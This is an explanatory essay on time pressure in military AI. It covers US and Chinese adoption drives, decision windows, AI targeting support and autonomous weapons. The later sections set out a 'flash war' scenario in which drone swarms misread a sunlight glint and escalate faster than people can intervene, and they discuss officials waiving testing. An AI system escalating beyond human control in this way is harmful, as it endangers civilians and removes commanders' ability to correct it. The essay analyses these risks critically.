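# Time pressure in military AI: the fear of falling behind and the shrinking time to decide

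## The two kinds of time pressure

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite pictures, steer drones, sort intelligence and propose targets. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines the term loosely, as machines doing tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. Much of the argument over these uses concerns two kinds of time pressure. Some fear that a state has only a few years to adopt the technology before a rival pulls ahead for good. Others worry that faster sensors, software and weapons leave a president or a commander only minutes or seconds to decide. The two are connected because a government that fears falling behind tends to buy machines that leave someone else less time to decide.

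### Years: the strategic window

A strategic window is a period, usually years long, in which a state believes it must act to keep an advantage or to stop a rival's lead from becoming lasting. American policy in 2026 is an example. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which was called the Department of Defense until late 2025. He predicted that AI would change military affairs "over the next decade" and reasoned that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

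President Trump followed in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He complained that earlier administrations had held back adoption with bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying their own systems, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Most of the memorandum's orders carry deadlines of 90 or 120 days. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to deal with a procurement system that cannot keep pace with the technology.

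The American phrases are not quite consistent. A race "for the foreseeable future" has no finishing line, so the leader has to win the lead again every year, whereas a state can win an "enduring" advantage once and keep it. Strategists call the benefit of adopting or acting before a rival a first-mover advantage, and it may be brief or lasting. Only a lasting one gives a government reason to think that it would lose the contest by delaying a few years. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande claim that the advantage will be lasting. They compare the software that will direct large numbers of drones to the first nuclear weapon, which they say gave its builder the upper hand for a generation.

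### Minutes: the decision window

A decision window is the time, in minutes, hours or days, that leaders or commanders have to decide after their side detects a threat or a target. The standard example is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American nuclear missiles on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors either that an attack was coming or that the warning was false. He correctly reported a malfunction. The time pressure on him came from the apparent attack, not from competition over who would lead in computing ten years later.

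Governments can face a decision window even when no missile is on its way. In May 2024 China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te. Neighbouring governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing to fight. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua used the episode to separate warning from interpretation. Software can flag unusual movements in seconds, but working out an opponent's intentions, and agreeing on them with allies, is much harder to speed up.

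### The time budget

A simple subtraction brings out what is at stake in a decision window. Start the clock when the other side launches. Some time passes before sensors notice, and more before officers and their software can tell what the sensors have seen. At the far end, any response takes a while to carry out, so an order that comes too late is useless. Whatever remains in the middle belongs to the people who must decide:

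time left to decide = time until the threat arrives − (time to detect + time to assess + time to respond)

An attacker can change two terms in this sum to leave the defender less time. Stephen Van Evera's MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), trace surprise to an attack's concealment, which lengthens the time to detect it, and its speed, which shortens the time until it arrives. The defender can gain some time on the other terms, and AI may help. Horowitz argues that software which recognises a launch sooner could "buy back time" for the person deciding. But the same technology can also quicken the attack, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether AI leaves leaders with more time or less.

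If no time is left to decide, the state must either absorb the attack before responding or make the decision in advance. Horowitz mentions two ways to decide in advance. Under launch on warning, a country prepares to fire its missiles before the incoming ones land. Under pre-delegation, leaders give lower commanders authority to fire ahead of time. The Soviet system Perimeter took a similar approach. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, though historians still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

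### Boyd's loop and the targeting cycle

Soldiers usually discuss speed in terms borrowed from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), the collected edition of his briefings on how people win fights, treats conflict as a contest between cycles of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as OODA loops. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the pilot has to look again.

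Boyd's advice was to run through this cycle faster than the opponent, or better, to get inside the opponent's cycle. His reason, given on the original charts in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), was that by the time the slower side has formed a picture of what is going on, the picture is out of date, which causes confusion and disorder. Boyd took a long time to pin the idea down. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, still described four steps in a straight line in 1989, and didn't need a sketch of the loop until his last briefing in the early 1990s. When Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, spoke in 2015 of operating at "machine speed", the appeal was largely Boyd's idea of acting before the opponent has finished thinking.

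The loop and the time budget overlap, since observing corresponds to detection, orienting to assessment, and acting to response. But Boyd measured speed against an opponent, whereas the time budget depends on when an attack will arrive. A government can be quicker than its rival at every step and still have only four minutes to think about nuclear war. A fighter pilot also wants a confused enemy, but confusion is much less desirable in an enemy that has nuclear missiles and must guess its opponent's intentions.

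For commanders and their staffs the equivalent of the loop is the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. AI most often enters this cycle as an AI decision-support system: software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks options for a human who decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, work through an imagined case:

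1. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement.
2. It returns a ranked list. Each entry carries a level of confidence, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.
3. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions.
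4. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The one munition on hand has a larger blast radius, and the estimate of civilian harm changes accordingly.
5. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

After the strike, somebody still has to find out what it hit. In this story the pressure comes from a chance that is slipping away. The decision window is just as real, though the people deciding are not under threat. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that the commander at step 5 chooses among options the software has already shaped and has little time to check them. The United States uses a system of this general type, Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026.

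### Who selects the target

Unlike decision support, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. Governments have no common definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American one depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that even a drone with advanced software is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

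That boundary has begun to seem too narrow. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software that chooses targets and commands other weapons, even if it runs only on a server. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems at all. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

How long a person has to decide depends on when the decision is made. A person using an autonomous weapon decides when activating it, perhaps hours before it encounters its target. A person using a decision-support system decides within the time available to act, at the end of a process that machines have sped up. An army can therefore keep a human in charge of every strike even though very little human thought goes into each one.

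### Striking first

The two windows lead to two different reasons for starting a war, which writers sometimes confuse. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent, leaving it only days or hours to act. Van Evera's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over the coming years, even if its enemy has no plan to attack. Japan fought the United States for this reason in 1941.

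Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first during a confrontation. It fails when a first strike can surprise the other side, shift the balance of forces and turn that shift into larger gains. If one state would gain by moving first, its opponent would too, so each has a reason not to wait.

Nuclear powers protect themselves from this with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, typically on submarines or mobile launchers. A leader who can still retaliate after the missiles land does not need to finish responding before they arrive, which removes much of the time pressure. Horowitz's main prediction follows from this: the more confidence a state has in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear systems in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. By the same reasoning, North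 Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. That confidence depends heavily on whether AI-assisted surveillance can track submarines and mobile launchers, which Horowitz thinks is far from certain.

### How one window closes the other

Suppose a government believes it has five years before a rival's lead in military AI becomes permanent, so it buys faster drones and software that shortens its targeting cycle. It may not intend to attack anyone, but its rival now has to plan for strikes that arrive sooner and with less warning, which leaves the rival less time to decide. The rival can regain some of that time by automating its own warning and response, and this gives the first government a new reason to fear falling behind. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safe leave others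 less safe.

Horowitz notes that the influence also runs in the opposite direction. Governments that expect wars at machine speed have a reason to adopt AI faster, sometimes against the instincts of cautious officers. The expectation of having little time to decide in war can therefore create a fear of falling behind. Van Evera adds a link that doesn't depend on new weapons. A state that thinks its power is waning wants disputes settled soon, so it cuts negotiations short and gives less warning of what it will fight over. His examples include Europe in 1914.

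It is unclear how firmly these links hold. Horowitz says nobody yet has the evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. Van Evera finds that the spiral in which each side fears the other's fear of attack almost never happens, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threatening and so don't expect others to fear them. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that cannot imagine frightening its rival is also unlikely to notice that its new systems have cut the rival's time to decide.

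### The time leaders think they have

Leaders can only estimate each quantity in the time budget, and they act on those estimates. In 1983 Soviet computers showed missiles minutes away. There were no missiles, and Moscow had all the time it wanted, but the false belief could still have started a war. Thinking there is an hour when there are ten minutes would also be dangerous, because leaders could act too late.

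The same goes for the strategic window. Van Evera calls such windows "common in perception, rare in reality", and he says much the same of the advantage in moving first. He quotes the German chancellor Bismarck, who thought preventive war was usually suicide "from fear of death". In *Causes of War*, Van Evera uses the two world wars, the Korean War and the 1967 Middle East war to argue that such mistaken beliefs caused many modern conflicts. His cases predate military machine learning and cannot show whether the present window is real. But they suggest that the window could do harm even if it is imaginary, because a government that believes in it will act as though it exists.

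Advocates of speed think both windows are real and want their own side to adopt first and decide faster. Their critics agree that the decision window is short, but blame faster systems for it and fear that nobody will have time to stop a crisis once it starts. Sceptics doubt that the race is real and expect any lead to be small or brief. The three groups disagree about how long a lead in military AI lasts, whether AI lengthens or shortens the time left to decide, whether a state would go to war to stop a rival's lead, and how well people and machines judge under a deadline.

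## The case for speed: adopt first and decide faster

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, used the First World War to explain why the American military should hurry. In 1914 the great powers went to war after decades of relative peace, with technology they barely understood, and sent cavalry with lances against machine guns. Their commanders had ridden in trains and talked on telephones, but they had not worked out what industry would do to a battlefield. Groen feared an "Information Age equivalent", as the news site Breaking Defense reported: staffs who plan by hand against an enemy who plans with AI. (Writers who fear haste take the opposite warning from 1914, about armies that moved too fast for diplomats.)

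Groen also drew on his career as a Marine intelligence officer. He remembered commanders making decisions from slides built the day before. Small units went into dangerous places without current intelligence, and when they came under fire they often had to wait by the radio while a headquarters worked out how to support them. American forces could usually survive this against the Iraqi army or the Taliban, but Groen didn't think they would against a modern, well-armed opponent. His point deserves weight in any comparison of risks, because slow decisions also kill soldiers, and people are unlikely to trace those deaths to software the military didn't buy.

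### The argument step by step

The argument starts from Boyd's loop. Suppose a headquarters needs twelve hours to turn reports into orders, and its opponent needs three. By the time the orders go out, the opponent has acted four times, and the slower staff may be sending reinforcements to a position it has already lost. It then begins its next cycle in a worse situation. Breaking Defense gives the example of France in 1940. The French had more tanks than the Germans, and most were better armed. But the Germans had put radios in every vehicle they could, while most French tank commanders used signal flags, and the German commanders decided faster.

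The advantage depends on the ratio between the two sides' speeds. If both headquarters halve their times, the opponent still acts four times for every order. No absolute speed is therefore fast enough, which helps explain why Hegseth expects the race to continue for the foreseeable future.

Some threats arrive faster than people can respond. If radar detects a swarm of fifty drones three kilometres away, flying at 30 metres a second, the defenders have 100 seconds before it arrives, or two seconds per drone. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) cites a Chinese writer who imagines thousands of cheap drones attacking together to exhaust expensive defences. People can't approve interceptions one at a time during attacks this fast, so they have to set the rules beforehand and let software fire. Fast missiles pose the same problem, as do cyberattacks that spread between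 computers before an analyst has read the first alert.

This step is hard to dispute, but it applies to fewer situations than its proponents sometimes suggest. It applies when a weapon is already on its way and the defender mainly has to hit it, but not when a general is choosing what to attack next week.

The third step is that a rival will adopt the technology anyway. A 2020 article in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma" from game theory. Two states each choose whether to test their AI carefully or rush it into service. Each would most like to rush while the other is careful, then for both to be careful, then for both to rush, and least of all to be careful while the other rushes. Each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful.

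The Chinese writer was warning of a danger of military AI, but also thought that no great power would dare to fall behind, as an advocate of speed would say. The conclusion depends on whether falling behind would hurt a state more than unreliable weapons would. If the weapons would hurt it more, the state should test carefully even while its rival rushes, and would face no dilemma.

Advocates conclude from these steps that delay is itself a risk, because an army that waits for more reliable software falls behind as its opponent's decisions keep getting faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, expects AI to bring "decision superiority", the ability to make better decisions sooner than the enemy.

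Speed might also help to keep the peace by deterring attacks. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes warfare, the Chinese scholars Jia and Wang (2020) argued that AI speeds up the "Boyd cycle" and makes conventional forces more effective. They thought this would strengthen great powers' ability to deter conventional attacks while leaving nuclear deterrence unaffected, and so help to preserve a fragile balance.

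### The American strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, the AI strategy of the Department of War, turns the argument into orders. He tells the department to "weaponize learning speed" and to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Cycle time is how long a loop of work takes, and the adoption rate is roughly how fast units take up new tools. The Chief Digital and AI Office must devise measures of "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for seven "pace-setting projects", and report the results to the Deputy Secretary every month:

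- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units together with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Breaking Defense (2026) suggested that one use could be software that directs the defence against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help manage battles. Their work would run from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
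- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulations of combat, so that American forces can practise against opponents who use AI.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** would replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". Hegseth does not explain what the pressure would consist of.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. An official told GovCIO Media that more than 800,000 people had used it by early January, about a month after its launch.
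- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to deploy AI agents in the department's routine office work.

Few of these would help a commander who has minutes to decide. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents mostly concern office work, and Open Arsenal concerns how quickly the Pentagon can produce a new weapon. Hegseth uses "speed" for purchasing and paperwork as well as battle, so evidence that one kind of speed wins wars does not automatically support the others.

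Each project has a single leader, and its intended users must give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He reasons, sensibly enough, that companies now replace their best models every few months, so a department that takes two years to approve one will always use old software. But the deadline gives testers a month at most, unless the company gives them access before release.

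#### Who can waive the rules

The department's own procedures stand in the way of such deadlines, and Hegseth calls them "blockers". His list includes limits on data sharing, contracting and hiring rules, testing and certification, and authorisations to operate, the approvals that software needs before it runs on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month to deal with them. It can waive any requirement that does not come from statute, such as a testing rule that the Pentagon wrote for itself, and it can refer other obstacles to more senior officials for a quick decision.

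Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Engineers normally test a weapon to reduce the risk of using it, but Hegseth counts the time they take as a risk in itself.

The memorandum also shifts the burden of proof onto those who resist adoption. An office that refuses the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Officials will review the funding of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI. A cautious officer could still object to a new system, but would find very little support in the memorandum.

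#### The risks Hegseth accepts

Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth does not define the term or set a limit on how imperfect alignment may be. He also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", though the department may have more time to test systems in peacetime than it would in war.

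Another order requires that, within 180 days, Pentagon contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Hegseth also wants models without company policies that restrict lawful military applications. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable for some lawful military task could then no longer use the contract to forbid that use.

Hegseth presents his comparison of the two risks as something the department "must accept", but gives no evidence for it. Groen's patrols are evidence that slowness can kill, but comparing the risks requires estimates of both how many people slowness would kill and how many an unreliable targeting system would kill, and the patrols can't provide the second.

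### A command for autonomous warfare

The Autonomous Warfare Command is the largest institution so far to come out of this thinking. Hegseth justified it with the war in Ukraine. In a speech reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said the lesson was that an army needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to change their equipment in quick cycles, with decisions and money closer to the front.

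Adaptation of this kind happens between battles. For example, when a drone unit finds that the enemy is jamming its radios, engineers send it a fix the following week, which leaves them time to test it. This is the easiest kind of speed to defend, because the army gains a great deal without giving commanders less time to think in a crisis.

The Pentagon sometimes blends faster adoption with faster decisions. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy paper built around "Mean Time to Effect", the time from when a force captures new data until it responds or adapts. The measure could therefore cover both a missile defence that fires in two seconds and a software update that takes a month, and an official told to lower the average could do so by speeding up either.

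A one-page memo of 30 November 2026 sets the timetable for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up career fields in robotics. It has until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act in some ways like a separate service. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October.

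A new command of this type needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories evidently don't intend to wait for Congress. If Congress does not provide the legislation, they write, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service will also set up its own component, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from the roughly $226 million the group had received before. Congress may not grant this almost 240-fold increase in full, but the request alone gives planners in Beijing reason to worry.

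### "Intelligentised" warfare in China

Chinese officers have a parallel theory, in which modern war has three stages. Mechanised war added engines and heavier firepower, "informatised" war connected forces through networks, and "intelligentised" war, which is still to come, will depend on AI and autonomous systems. In 2017, Xi Jinping called for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to "accelerate" this development. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, of the American research organisation CNA, studied 52 Chinese articles on the subject from the following three years, most of them from the PLA Daily.

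The articles contain much of the American argument. They predict that AI will speed up the whole OODA loop, from collecting intelligence to making decisions, and some predict that machines will decide in milliseconds. Some also argue that moving first is a growing advantage. One called striking first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

According to an article in the PLA Daily (2021), one turn of the OODA loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. Its last example is the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones found and struck their targets almost at once. That example describes a single aircraft that carries both a camera and a weapon, while three days sounds more like the work of a large staff. Armies have become much faster at hitting the targets they find, but the figures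 don't show that generals now understand a war in near real time.

Senior officers still make this argument. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, August 2026) describes an article in the journal *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. There was already a precedent, since the United States had used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran.

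The PLA's requests to suppliers are better evidence than its newspaper articles because they show what it is trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by the Georgetown University centre CSET, examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted decision-support systems, better sensors and software to combine data, partly to make its decisions faster.

#### Is China in the same hurry?

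Chinese texts are noticeably more cautious about rushing software into service, but they also favour speed in battle. For example, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems evolve towards intelligence"), a PLA Daily article of 12 November 2026 published online by China Military Online, makes a case that Hegseth would agree with most of. It argues that competition is driving this evolution, that states are trying to avoid a visible gap, and that the side which improves faster gains more the longer a war lasts. It also recommends giving many small units authority to decide by themselves under rules fixed in advance.

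They want every system to pass a stability test before it enters service, and they want points in the decision chain where a person must review the output. A system with little confidence in its answer should, in their view, hand the question to a human. Hegseth lists testing among the things that may block progress, while they want it as a condition of going ahead. They also warn of an arms race and call for international limits on military AI.

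Chinese writers also insist that humans stay in charge. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword. The number of articles on AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the number affirming the commander's final authority over AI rose faster, from 45 to 153.

Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI can make up for commanders he doesn't trust, and that this matters more to him than speed. Xi has removed most of the senior officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. If Lim is right, an American slowdown would do little to reduce China's interest in military AI.

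Xi's statements on pace are mixed. In July 2026 he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Hegseth's memorandum does not use the word "gradually", but Xi also called for "decisive" progress in modernising the armed forces that same week.

These articles come from a newspaper that belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints what the commission authorises, and none of them shows that Chinese units test their software more carefully than American ones do. But the doubts also appear elsewhere. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the Chinese experts feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side. Many also thought that AI gave China a chance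 to overtake the United States, but worried that the PLA was still behind.

Each side thinks it has reason to hurry. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, told Lawfare that Americans worry about China catching up, while the Chinese worry that they are behind and that the gap may be growing. They can't both be right about whether the gap is shrinking or growing, but the third step of the argument depends only on both sides being afraid, and the evidence for that is fairly good.

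### When speed pays

The case for adopting first depends on how long a lead lasts. If a rival copies a new system within a year, the state that hurried gets a year's advantage and is left with any faults it missed. Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention France's eventual victory in the war. Even a brief lead is valuable if fighting breaks out during it, but a government cannot usually count on that unless it plans to start the fighting.

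The case for deciding faster depends on the cost of mistakes, and some simple arithmetic helps here:

value of a day's decisions = number of decisions × (share right × gain from a right one − share wrong × loss from a wrong one)

Suppose a staff makes four decisions a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Each right decision gains one point and each wrong one loses ten, so the day is worth 4 × (0.95 − 0.5), or 1.8 points. If software lets the staff make twenty decisions a day but the share of mistakes rises to 10 per cent, the day is worth 20 × (0.9 − 1), a loss of 2 points. If each mistake lost only two points, the same change would raise the day's value from 3.4 points to 14.

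These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument works in some situations and fails in others. Speed multiplies the average value of a decision, whether that value is positive or negative. For a gun crew facing a swarm of drones, a wasted shot does little harm, while hesitation may lose the ship. But for an officer reading a nuclear warning, one mistake could outweigh any number of good decisions.

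Groen would object that the calculation gives a right decision one point however late it comes. The objection is fair, because on a fast battlefield a correct decision may be worth almost nothing if it comes a day late, and then the careful staff is losing too. The comparison has to count both wrong decisions and late ones.

The monthly reports Hegseth ordered will track speed better than errors. They must cover deployment velocity, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and the last might reflect some mistakes. But the unclassified memorandum doesn't require a count of false targets, strikes on friendly troops or bad recommendations. A project could keep reporting faster cycles for months after the harm from its errors had begun to outweigh the benefit of its speed.

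## The case against: faster systems leave no time to stop a crisis

Critics of faster military AI think that in a crisis between two well-armed states, nobody would catch a faulty recommendation in time to limit the harm, because the other side's machines would already be responding to the mistake. They fear inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies because one side's steps affect the other in ways nobody intended.

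Many who make this case accept that rivals will push each other to go faster. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. He quoted Robert Work, the official who had spoken of operating at "machine speed", asking how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how it would work.

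### The flash war

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, want a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because of how such weapons might react to each other. Their paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) describes a severe political crisis in which two states have moved swarms of armed drones close together. Neither government has chosen to fight. But a swarm that is slow to respond to an attack may be destroyed before it can shoot back, so each side lets its software respond within a fraction of a second.

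Then sunlight glints off something, and one swarm's software classifies the glint as a rocket flame. The swarm fires. The other swarm's sensors now detect a real attack, and its software returns fire, as its designers intended. Within seconds, officers on both sides have reports of an enemy attack, and neither side knows that a glint of sunlight started it. A sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the same exchange.

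Two automated systems can drive each other to extremes even when neither is badly written. In 2011 the price of a biology textbook on Amazon climbed to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. To take invented percentages, suppose one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other 25 per cent more. Each rule makes sense for the seller who chose it, but together they raise the price by almost 24 per cent a round, so a $100 book passes $20 million within 60 rounds. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

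Those sellers had weeks to notice. They could also have tested their programs against each other beforehand, whereas an army can test its swarm only against a guess at the enemy's software. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, has a related worry that computers may work too fast for people to recognise and correct a machine's mistake (summarised in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

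*The Autonomous Conductor*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, extends the argument from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems such as Russia's Svod, which combines reports from drones and other sensors so that units can strike sooner. With less time to check ambiguous information, officers could escalate a crisis by accident even if a person approved every strike.

### The flash crash of 2010

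Scharre calls the runaway exchange a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. Markets were already under stress when, at 2:32 that afternoon, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The same investor had once needed more than five hours to sell as many. The program took 20 minutes because its selling rate depended on trading volume, not on price or time, according to the regulators' report quoted in *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013).

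Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers can trade many times a second. They soon held as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell, often to each other, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. The selling program responded to heavy trading by selling more. Suppose it sold one contract for every ten traded (another invented ratio). If traders passed a single contract around ten times, the program would sell one more, though no new buyer had appeared.

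At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders, after which prices recovered. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the original program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Apparently, interrupting the loop was enough, without removing the original cause. The crash lasted 36 minutes and took about 9 per cent off the Dow Jones share index, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021).

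*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) points out that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. People would probably also have to start a flash war, for example through a crisis that had already brought the two swarms within range.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An exchange can halt all its trading at once, but that may not be enough when there are several exchanges. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) recounts that New York did not pause when Chicago did. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the common rule that American regulators approved the next month: if a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every American market had to stop trading it for five minutes.

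Nobody has that authority over two armies. Scharre warned that battlefields lack such fail-safes, in an article excerpted by his research institute (CNAS, 2018). A state that pauses alone may lose its swarm, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to pause first. Nor can anyone reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices.

In another respect, the comparison overstates how easily a flash war could happen. A share price can fall as fast as computers can trade, but weapons have to travel, and they run out. Altmann and Sauer expect the smallest drones to carry a few hundred grams at most. Two swarms of these drones might destroy each other in minutes, but people in government would then be making the decisions again, and they might have hours, though tense ones, to work out what had happened.

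The danger is greater where distance hardly matters, as in cyberattacks. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, reports that he expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously there. He thinks fighting at machine speed along a whole front could be several decades away on land and at sea.

Whether a flash war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons also matters a great deal. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have given "strategic stability" two meanings, which Schwartz and Horowitz repeat. In the narrow sense, it means that no country has a reason to attempt a disarming first strike on a nuclear opponent. In the broad sense, it means that nuclear-armed states don't fight each other at all. A clash between their drones over a disputed sea would end stability in the broad sense, but not necessarily in the narrow one.

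Altmann and Sauer worry that it could end both. Small drones could attack the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker could hardly count on disarming its enemy this way, but the possibility would make a nuclear-armed state more nervous about any swarm nearby.

Armed forces' decades of experience with weapons that fire by themselves is some reason for calm, but little evidence of what would happen if those weapons faced machines that reacted to them and shot back. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode for threats that arrive too fast for people to respond to. A ship's crew decides when to switch it on. Crews have seldom used these modes in combat, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries fired on their own side. The defences also follow narrow rules and mostly shoot at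 incoming missiles and shells.

### Signals of restraint

In a standoff, a government often wants to look both firm and cautious. Scharre's example is an order that allows soldiers to use force to defend themselves but tells them not to start a war. The order is vague, but he thinks people can handle it because their commander trusts them to judge the situation on the spot. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as people do, though he concedes they might. He thinks adding a lot of autonomy would have made the Cuban missile crisis more "brittle".

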